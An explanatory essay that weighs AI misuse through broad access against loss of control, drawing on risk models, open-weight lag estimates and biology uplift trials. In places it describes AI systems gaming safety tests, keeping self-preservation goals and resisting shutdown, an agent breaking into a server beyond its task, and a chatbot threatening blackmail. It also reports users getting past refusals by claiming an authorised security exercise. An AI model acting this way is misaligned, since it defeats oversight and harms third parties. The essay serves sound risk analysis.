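# Misuse through broad access or loss of control: which catastrophic AI risk should rank higher?

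## What are the two risks, and what does it mean to rank them?

A catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is a risk that AI will cause, or help people cause, harm on a vast scale, such as a million deaths. Two of these risks, misuse and loss of control, compete for attention and money. In misuse, a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Misuse becomes more worrying with broad access, meaning that very many people can use a capability through cheap services, downloadable models or stolen models. In loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is impossible or requires extreme sacrifices. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about which risk deserves more concern.

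In a case of misuse that began on 25 September 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker set AI agents to break into company websites, using instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. (An agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out complex tasks with little or no supervision.) According to IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'*, the security researcher Snorre Fagerland found that the agents had got into sites belonging to more than 100 companies, at about $50 in AI usage fees per break-in. This was far from a catastrophe. One victim, the appliance maker SharkNinja, said its breached site held only product support information. The greater worry is that thousands of people could use AI to try to make a deadly pathogen.

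Full-scale loss of control exists only in hypothetical stories. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) includes one in which nobody wants the harm that results. A company trains a system to plan, tests it for bad behaviour, and retrains it until it passes. The system passes because it has learned what the tests reward, but it keeps a goal of self-preservation that the retraining failed to remove. As users come to trust it, it gradually gains power and supervision slackens, until so many people use it that switching it off would be extremely disruptive. It then secures some of its hardware against shutdown and pursues a goal that harms people, who find the system difficult or impossible to stop.

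In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that both risks are catastrophic and that the same work often does not reduce both. They see the two as in tension because AI that faithfully pursues human goals can still serve people whose goals are terrible, and because many current techniques for making AI faithful plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. If they are right, somebody has to decide which risk matters more, at least at the margin.

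### The vocabulary of the dispute

Developers try to prevent misuse with safeguards, which are meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests but work unevenly. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* describes a man with almost no hacking ability who used two commercial coding agents. They refused ten times in all, and he got past the refusals by claiming to run an authorised security exercise. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* describes another campaign, in which commercial models kept refusing to attack anything and the operator turned to weaker, open-weight models that he could run locally. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model's trained parameters, and can therefore try to remove its safeguards.

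Whether broad access leads to catastrophe depends partly on how much uplift the AI gives, meaning how much it raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools already available to them. A criminal who could have bought an equally good hacking kit for the same price gets no uplift from AI. The risk also depends on how easily the intended victims can protect themselves. Analysts call this the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack with a technology compared with defending against it.

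The most widely reviewed definition of loss of control comes from Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed. They define it as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. (Their glossary has a slightly lower bar, "no clear path to regaining control".) Three conditions must all hold. The systems must be capable enough to undermine human control, and Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that none yet were. The systems must also tend to use those capabilities in that way, and people must deploy them where the systems have, or can gain, the access to do damage. Bengio and colleagues distinguish this active form from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many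 decisions that they gradually stop exercising control.

Misalignment is the usual explanation for the harmful propensity. A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Developers can still have control of a misaligned system, so the word shouldn't be used to mean loss of control, though it often is. Bengio and colleagues describe a chatbot that told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you". Nobody had intended that output, so the chatbot was misaligned in their sense, but its developer could have taken it offline at any time.

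Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that writers on the subject rarely say what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense comes in degrees and depends on who holds it and at what level. If a firm's software agent wipes its customer records, the firm has lost control of those records, but the country has lost no control. On this account, people can lose some control through AI far below superintelligence, and this has been possible for a long time. The definition seems right as an analysis of the word, but using it to rank the two risks would bias the result toward loss of control, since small losses of control are surely more common than catastrophes of any kind. The narrower sense used by Bengio and colleagues allows a fairer comparison with misuse that kills a million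 people.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

In 2019 most analysts divided AI risks into misuse and accidents, where an accident was harm from a system behaving in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both labels identify only the last step in a causal chain, the person who misused the system or the system that failed. They also considered how a technology changes the incentives of everyone around it, which they called a structural perspective. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables required fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, and on a prominent but contested reading this helped to turn largely defensive decisions into a huge war, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe count a cause as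 structural if changing any one person's behaviour would have left the level of risk about the same.

Some events that look like plain accidents also have structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

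Misuse through broad access only roughly fits the category of misuse, and loss of control only roughly fits the category of accidents. Broad access is itself a structural condition, because imprisoning one hacker leaves the capability just as easy for others to obtain. Zwetsloot and Dafoe include among their structural questions whether a technology produces dual-use capabilities that spread easily.

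The word "accident" suggests bad luck to some readers. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x risk dichotomy*, one reader takes the post to mean that much of the existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects) may come from negligence, which is neither an accident nor misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disagrees about the word, pointing out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Shah's usage is more practical for products that a company chooses to release. An accident is then any AI harm that nobody intended, whether it comes from misalignment, error or poor organisation. This definition covers most loss of control scenarios, but almost all accidents fall far short of loss of control.

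Hendrycks and colleagues divide catastrophic AI risks into four categories by cause. Malicious use has an intentional cause. The AI race has an environmental cause, because competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems. Organisational risks are accidents that arise from complex systems and weak safety culture. Rogue AIs, which pursue goals against human interests, have a cause internal to the technology. Loss of control corresponds closely to rogue AIs. Misuse through broad access is only part of malicious use, which also includes governments and corporations using AI to entrench their own power.

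The AI race and organisational failure contribute to both misuse and loss of control. In one example, a company in a race skimps on information security, its model leaks, and someone with bad intentions obtains it. In another, competition and poor safety practice lead to the release of a powerful system that nobody can control. Somebody who thinks competition is the root cause could therefore care little about which risk ranks higher, since slowing the race would help with both.

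### Cases on the line

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm. It sorts risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because the remedies differ. A developer guards against malicious users by restricting access to dangerous capabilities, and against a misaligned system by trying to train it better and then treating it like an untrusted insider. The paper acknowledges that these areas overlap, since a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company.

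Intent is still the most usable way to classify hard cases. A case is misuse if the harm depended on a person wanting it. If no person wanted the harm, the case is either loss of control or a milder, related failure.

Someone could order an agent to spread and destroy, and a weak version of this has already happened. A month after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, an open-source project turned it into an agent called ChaosGPT, with instructions to "destroy humanity". It compiled research on nuclear weapons and sent some tweets. Hendrycks and colleagues classify this as malicious use, whereas Bengio and colleagues treat deliberate instruction as one possible route to loss of control. Both are reasonable, since a more competent agent might escape its creator's control too. By the rule of intent it is misuse, and the obvious remedies (safeguards, vetting of users, limits on who can obtain the model)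 are also those for misuse. Classifying it this way moves some probability of extinction from loss of control to misuse, so anyone who compares two published estimates needs to check where each one counts this scenario.

Suppose a user asks an agent to repair some software, and the agent breaks into a supplier's server to fetch a file it needs. To the supplier, this looks just like the September hacking campaign. But Fagerland's hacker wanted break-ins, so those agents were doing what the hacker had asked even when they showed initiative, such as when they searched digital records for related infrastructure after a first approach had failed. The user in the repair case did not ask for a break-in. That attack is an accident, and probably a case of misalignment on the broad definition of Shah and colleagues, which covers harm that a system knowingly causes against its developer's intent. It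 would become loss of control only if the operators could not stop the agent, or could do so only at enormous cost. If they shut it down the same afternoon, the incident should count only as evidence about loss of control.

A state that uses advanced AI against its own people or its neighbours, when hardly anyone else has such AI, is harder to classify. This is misuse because the state intends the harm, but it does not depend on broad access. (Shah and colleagues define misuse as going against the developer's intent, so their definition would miss some cases, since the state may be the developer.) Hendrycks and colleagues call it "top-down" misuse, as opposed to "bottom-up" misuse by citizens. Its extreme form is power concentration, in which a small group gains lasting dominance through exclusive control of advanced AI. Top-down misuse should be considered separately from the two main risks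 because keeping AI in few hands makes it easier, while making bottom-up misuse harder.

### Three meanings of "ranks higher"

Even people who agree on all these definitions can mean different things when they say that one risk ranks above the other:

- It is more likely to happen within some stated period.
- It is worse in expectation, i.e. its probability multiplied by its severity is larger. This is close to the ordinary technical sense of risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm.
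- It has the better claim on the next unit of effort. Here what counts is how much expected harm another research team or another million dollars would remove, which depends on how solvable the problem is and how many people already work on it.

The three kinds of ranking can differ widely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a misuse catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and would kill 10 million people, while loss of control has a 1% chance and would kill 8 billion. Misuse is ten times as likely, but loss of control causes eighty times as many expected deaths, 80 million against 1 million. Now suppose one more team could cut the chance of the misuse catastrophe from 10% to 5%, or the chance of loss of control from 1% to 0.995%. Working on misuse would save 500,000 lives in expectation and working on loss of control 400,000, so the team should work on misuse. If it could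 cut the chance of loss of control to 0.99%, it should work on that instead. Nobody can estimate effects that small with any confidence, which is a good reason to distrust firm rankings of the third kind, by how much good additional work would do.

Shah and colleagues openly mix the meanings. They leave AI mistakes out of their plan because they think mistakes are significantly less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment. They leave structural risks out partly because an AI developer can do much less about them. This second omission doesn't imply that structural risks are small, and a government, which can change laws and institutions, might sensibly rank them near the top.

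Much of the apparent disagreement arises because people use different thresholds of harm and different time periods. A security official who has to worry about a million deaths in the next three years may name misuse, while a philosopher who asks what could permanently end humanity's prospects this century may name loss of control. Both could be right. Researchers who ask survey respondents only which risk is "greater" will mix such answers together.

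People who agree on the meaning of "ranks higher", the threshold and the period can still disagree on several empirical questions. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute over loss of control to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Much also depends on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff would give people time to notice and correct failures, and a fast one might not. For misuse, the corresponding unknowns are the amount of uplift and the offence-defence balance.

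## How could broad access to AI lead to a catastrophe?

The danger of broad access depends on uplift, the offence-defence balance, how many people have the capability, how many of them want to cause mass death, and which practical obstacles AI leaves in their way. A simple model multiplies these factors together. Nobody knows them well enough to calculate the actual risk, but the model helps to show how risk grows as access spreads.

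### One success among many attempts

Suppose that one in 1,000 people with access to a capable model wants to cause mass death, and that one in ten of those makes a serious attempt in a given year. With the AI's help, one attempt in five gets past the practical obstacles, such as acquiring materials and skills and keeping the plan secret. Defenders stop or contain half of those. The chance that a randomly chosen person with access causes a catastrophe in a given year is then 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/5 × 1/2, or 1 in 100,000. These numbers are invented, and the true share of would-be mass murderers may be far lower.

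Call this yearly probability p, and let N be the number of people with access. If they act independently, the chance that none of them succeeds is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1 in 100,000, the yearly risk is about 1% with 1,000 people, about 9.5% with 10,000, and about 63% with 100,000. The risk grows almost in proportion to the number of people at first, then more slowly because no probability can exceed 100%. Over a decade, a yearly risk of 1% adds up to nearly 10%.

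AI can raise N by getting cheaper and easier to obtain, and p by giving better help. Safeguards, policing and vaccines lower p. Because the factors in p multiply, halving any one of them halves p. A government that doesn't know how to reduce murderous intent could therefore lower p as much as if it had halved that intent, by halving the chance that an attack succeeds.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is unlikely. Attackers would use the same few models and face the same defences, so if AI turns out to be useless for making some weapon, it will be useless to all of them. Suppose there is an even chance that p is 2 in 100,000 for everyone and an even chance that it is zero. The average is still 1 in 100,000, but the risk from 100,000 people falls from 63% to about 43%. In this case, the formula overstates the chance that at least one attack succeeds. But if one does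 succeed, more are likely to follow, since other people can copy what worked.

AI agents make N harder to count, because one person can use them to make many attempts, as in the September 2026 hacking campaign. But copies of the same model will often fail for the same reasons, so 1,000 agents are probably much less dangerous than 1,000 independent attackers.

The formula also uses the same p for everyone, as if all were equally skilled. Differences in skill hardly change the result if the average p stays the same. For example, if 100 people have a 1% chance each and the other 99,900 have none, the yearly risk is again about 63%. The exception is a person who is almost certain to succeed, since one such person is enough. The bigger problem is that newcomers may differ in skill from the people who had access first. Suppose the first 1,000 are specialists with a p of 1 in 100,000, and the next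 99,000 are novices with a p of 1 in a million. The yearly risk is then about 10% rather than 63%. How much broad access raises the risk therefore depends on whether AI closes the gap between novices and specialists.

Finally, the formula holds defences fixed. A first attack that killed 500 people would probably lead governments to restrict materials and watch for imitators, which would lower p for later attackers. Meanwhile, attackers would learn from failed attempts and get better models. The formula therefore describes a single year reasonably well, but not a century.

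### Sotos's model of biotechnology

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician Sotos (2017) used the same arithmetic to ask how long civilisations last, partly to explain why astronomers see no sign of others. E is the number of people, groups or states that control a means of ending civilisation, and P is the yearly probability that each of them triggers it. Civilisation survives for y years with probability (1 − P)^(E × y). When P is small, the median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years, so it depends only on the product of E and P.

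Sotos puts E at about 2 for nuclear weapons, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. A median survival time of 1,000 years then requires a P of at most 0.00035 for each leader. Biotechnology could make E much larger. Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for work on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. He found more than 1.5 million author names, almost 180,000 of which appeared on at least five papers. He thinks a few innovations could quickly raise E to 10,000. If each of those 10,000 people had a 1 in 10 million chance per year of ending civilisation, the chance of it ending within ten years would be about 1%.

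Sotos also imagines hospitals that employ a million people to engineer viruses for cancer patients. Keeping the risk to 1% per decade would then require a P below one in a billion, which he suspects is impossible given human nature. If E grows by 1% a year, a median survival time of 600 years falls to about 190.

The structure of this model is more useful than its numbers. Someone who has published five papers on genetics usually can't build a weapon that ends civilisation, and Sotos accepts that far fewer people engineer artificial organisms. His values for P are assumptions, and the model also assumes that every triggered weapon works and that nobody learns from near misses. P includes accidents as well as malice, so only part of the resulting risk is misuse. On the other hand, more people could kill a million than could end civilisation, so both E and P should be larger for a catastrophe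 that kills a million.

Sotos calls his survival times a best case because letting P vary around its average would shorten them. This is right if P varies from person to person, but wrong if everyone has the same P and nobody knows its value. In the even-chance example above, that kind of uncertainty lowered the risk.

AI has almost no role in Sotos's paper, but it is easy to see where it would fit. It could add people to E who have never published a paper on genetics or worked in a laboratory. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis extends the same worry to any invention that would devastate civilisation by default.)

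### How access broadens

N can grow simply because prices fall. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. By that estimate, the price of performance comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4 fell from about $20 per million tokens (the small units of text that models process) in mid-2023 to about $0.40 three years later.

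The AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains why this matters for misuse. The best model at any moment costs more and more to train, but the cost of matching a given level of performance falls quickly. As Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, points out, somebody who wants to attack a power grid needs a fixed level of capability and doesn't care whether better models exist. Often only a couple of years separate the time when a task needs a world-class computing cluster from the time when a high-end gaming chip is enough. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has a shorter estimate. In August 2025 it put the delay before models on consumer hardware match frontier performance at a year or less. (Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time.)

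Open-weight releases also take away most of the developer's control, because other people can copy the model's parameters, or weights. With a closed model, these stay with the developer. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the developer can't withdraw the copies or, by default, see what people do with them. The freedom to run and alter a model privately also helps scientists who need to inspect it and hospitals that can't send patients' data to an outside company.

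A thief who copies the weights of a closed model gains the same freedom. If the thief is a state that keeps the copy to itself, access hardly broadens. If the copy reaches the internet, the effect is the same as an open release, possibly of a more capable model than any that developers have chosen to release openly. Sharing weights with selected users is also risky. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's release of LLaMA 1 in March 2023 as evidence that developers struggle to control who uses the weights.

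Safeguards may prevent people with access to a model from using its dangerous capabilities. Some users of closed models get past refusals by lying about their purpose, but the developer can notice, ban them and fix the weakness. A developer that releases a model's weights loses most of these options. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that monitoring and bans require control over access. A model trained to refuse harmful requests still refuses them after release, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily.

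Several recent open-weight models had weak safeguards to begin with. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, only occasionally refused cyber tasks, and the testers easily got around the refusals. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. When the two institutes jointly tested the larger Kimi K3, its safeguards did not block offensive cyber work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

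Hardware still limits who can run the best open models privately. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes Kimi K3 as a download of about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for it lists at least 64 specialised chips. Models that fit on a single chip score much lower. Most people must therefore rent the largest models from a hosting company, which knows which model it is running and could agree to monitor its use. A criminal who wants privacy has to accept a weaker model or pay for a lot of equipment.

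### How far behind are open-weight models?

The lag between closed and open-weight models shows how soon a new capability may escape its developer's control. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures it by taking an open model's score and looking back to the day when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. Other researchers use different tests, with broadly similar results:

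| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026, reported by Tom's Hardware | Length of task that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber only | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |

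Raschka's figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. The lag grows every day until somebody releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was about six months behind.

Open models' lag has narrowed on AISI's cyber tests, where it was 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The lag in general ability shows no clear trend. In Raschka's data, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

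These estimates may understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public benchmarks (standard tests) with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that the private tests may overstate the gap, because private testers often run open models through outside companies whose versions may perform worse than the originals. The gap can also be larger on the hardest tasks. For example, Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at building exploits (working attacks that use a weakness in software).

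A lag of about half a year seems a fair working assumption for cyber capabilities. None of these figures measures help with biological weapons, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber tests.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues define the marginal risk of open models as how much they increase the risk of intentional misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. Suppose 1,000 people each have an 8 in a million chance of success per year without a new model and a 10 in a million chance with it. The yearly risk that at least one of them succeeds rises from about 0.8% to about 1%, so the model's marginal risk is about 0.2 percentage points.

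*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps that Kapoor and colleagues propose for estimating this difference:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models.
3. Assess the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of the extra risk.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against that extra risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

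Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including bioweapons, cyberattacks and scams, and found that most past studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. This criticism was fair in February 2024, but it didn't show that the marginal risk was small in every case. Kapoor's team also expected the risk to change as models and defences improved, and open models have become far more capable since then.

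The choice of baseline can determine the conclusion before anyone looks at the evidence. An open model that can carry out much of a network attack adds a great deal of danger compared with web search, but it may add little compared with a closed model that anyone can rent and trick into helping. Comparing each release only with the previous one is especially misleading, because ten releases that each raise p by 10% look harmless individually but together multiply it by about 2.6. A government that wants to know how much danger AI has added should use a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2022, while a company deciding whether to release one more model has good reason to look at the change from today.

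### Adaptation buffers

A dangerous capability usually appears in a few closed models before it spreads. Toner calls this delay an adaptation buffer, during which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls the general aim societal adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from a capability that has spread to a given extent. In the formula, this means taking N as given and lowering either p or the damage that a successful attack does.

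For cyber, Toner suggests helping operators of power grids and similar systems to rework their security, building the best models into defensive software before attackers get equivalent ones, and planning for recovery. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease monitoring and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. (She stresses that she isn't an expert in either field and offers these as a sketch.)

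A buffer can last longer than the lag of open-weight models because Toner starts it when people can clearly forecast a capability. Better forecasts and a later wide release both lengthen it, but forecasts help only if somebody acts on them. Six months is very little time to re-engineer a water utility, let alone build vaccine factories.

One of these buffers may already have run out. Toner's essay, a response to a March 2025 paper, argues that the buffer had begun for models that help novices create known pathogens. She cites OpenAI's statement that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices do this. By April 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, compared with 147.3 for o3, a leading OpenAI model from April 2025. General ability is an imperfect guide to how useful a model is in biology, but it would be unwise to assume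 that only closed models can still give novices this help.

Toner doesn't claim that adaptation will definitely work. Somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer in which to adapt. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil, she is pessimistic about avoiding catastrophe.

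### Biology and cyber compared

Cyberattacks have fewer physical obstacles. An attacker has to find a weakness and then build an exploit for it, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains, and an AI agent can work on both from a computer. A failed attempt sets the attacker back little and is often obvious within minutes, so the attacker can try again. In one AISI test, models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, a leading closed model of November 2025, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. Both models got equally far but stalled well short of the end. The simulation lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms, so real, well-defended networks should be harder to attack.

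A biological attacker has to obtain materials and equipment, work with living organisms and deliver the weapon. AI can give advice at every stage. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Troubleshooting advice replaces some of the experience that novices lack, but not manual skill or a supplier willing to sell. Only uplift trials can show how far a novice gets with such advice in a real laboratory.

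The offence-defence balance in cybersecurity depends largely on speed. Defenders can copy a software fix to millions of machines at almost no cost, which is a large advantage over vaccine programmes, but they have to do it before attackers exploit the flaw. Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, so attackers could have used them to find and exploit the flaws before users were protected.

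Advocates of open models reply that defenders benefit from them too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a system which stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, who opposes the open release of dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Both arguments seem right, but for different victims. A technology company with good engineers may well gain more from open models than it loses, while a small hospital with old equipment probably won't.

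In biology, defenders have their best chances before anything is released. They can screen orders and restrict access to dangerous materials, and an attacker who fails has lost money and perhaps months of work. Once a contagious agent is spreading, the advantage shifts sharply to the attacker. According to Sotos, defenders then have limited time to detect the attack, identify the agent, and develop, test, manufacture, distribute and administer a remedy, perhaps in billions of doses. A remedy for one agent may do nothing against the next. Protective equipment and clean indoor air are promising partly because they don't depend on knowing which pathogen is coming.

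Cyberattacks and biological attacks also differ in how they cause deaths when they succeed. Most people who break into computers want money or information, and even after a very damaging break-in, victims can usually restore their systems. To kill a million people, a cyberattack would have to keep essential services such as power and water down across a large area for a long time while operators worked to repair them. A contagious pathogen keeps spreading without further effort from the attacker. In the model's terms, cyberattacks have a much higher p for modest harm, but biological attacks probably have a higher p for a million deaths, despite the greater obstacles. Nearly all AI-assisted attacks would be cyberattacks, so even a hundredfold increase in the total could be weak evidence about the risk of a catastrophe that large.

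## How much has AI helped attackers so far?

Nobody has publicly documented a successful biological attack that relied on AI, so the evidence about biology comes mainly from experiments. These can compare people who have AI with people who don't, but the participants aren't trying to kill anyone. For cyber, researchers can now examine many attacks by people with real motives, but nobody can observe how the same attack would have gone without AI.

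### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of AI's help to beginners in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use large language models (LLMs, the type of AI behind chatbots) and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The LLM group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters against dangerous requests.

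Participants worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions during the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a virus that doesn't cause disease, and measuring RNA. They got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

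The main outcome was success at all three of the middle tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) managed it, and the difference was not significant. The LLM group did somewhat better at keeping cells alive, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, although a gap of that size could be chance. The LLM group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the staff tracked.

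Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks. They estimated that LLM users were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have lowered success, though they estimated a probability of about 85% that it helped. This analysis was not part of the original plan, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

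The trial is good evidence against the most alarming claim about mid-2025 models, that anyone with a chatbot could do a virologist's work, but much weaker evidence against smaller effects that would still matter. Hong's team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were far lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

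Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe from many independent attackers is 1%. If AI made each attacker 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the risk would rise to about 1.4%, or about 2.6% at the top of the interval. Uplift could also compound across the stages of an attack. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely at each of five independent stages, success at all five would be more than five times as likely. The trial gives little support for such compounding, since the estimate for its three-task sequence was only 1.32 times (interval 0.69 to 2.35), but a real attack would involve more stages.

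The effect was small partly because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and wrong materials for the assembly task. The users' inexperience probably mattered too, since novices may not recognise a bad answer or know what to ask next, and 40% of the LLM group never uploaded a picture for the AI to look at. But people who used the models more heavily did no better at keeping cells alive, so more practice with chatbots might not have changed much. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone.

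It is unclear whether the trial makes a real attack look too easy or too hard. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't need to buy anything and never had to combine the tasks into one project. But a determined attacker could study at home, get help from other people and spend far more than 156 hours on the work.

No published laboratory trial seems to have repeated this comparison with models released in 2026. The newer evidence comes mostly from work on computers, where AI helps more. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. This figure can't be compared directly with 1.42 because the tasks and the measure of success differed, but it fits the idea that manual work is the harder part for a novice.

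Automation could remove some of that manual work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks that need both biology and programming, and leading models match or exceed human experts on it. In one laboratory test, an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which successfully assembled DNA. The test covered one procedure and used expensive equipment that few would-be attackers own. Still, if such robots become easy to rent, the trial's result will matter much less.

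### What developers say about biological weapons

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) with each major release. The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model passes CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. It passes CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon.

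Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it is not fully confident that the model has them. The classification is partly a precaution, since Anthropic would have needed compelling evidence not to apply it. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It expects the model could materially improve an expert team's chances of developing a novel bioweapon.

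The best evidence for CB-2 came from a harmless exercise. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using LLMs, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a plant specialist outperformed all three teams that had one. Expert graders thought the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. In a separate trial, teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. The model helped least with acquiring and producing the agent, where physical obstacles matter most.

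Anthropic reached the same two verdicts for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. The model's card describes CB-1 as meaningfully helping someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon, and gives the negative verdict on CB-2 "with some uncertainty". The June and September verdicts may rest on slightly different tests, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons. Mythos 5.2, released in November, also stayed below CB-2. According to passages of its card quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, no team's report in this kind of exercise has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

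Anthropic defines the thresholds for these assessments, runs most of the tests and decides whether its own product has passed. Thezvi agrees with the verdict on Mythos 5.2 but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have changed it. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an independent critique of the Mythos 5.1 verdict, points out that the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. With so few people, choosing different experts could plausibly change the result.

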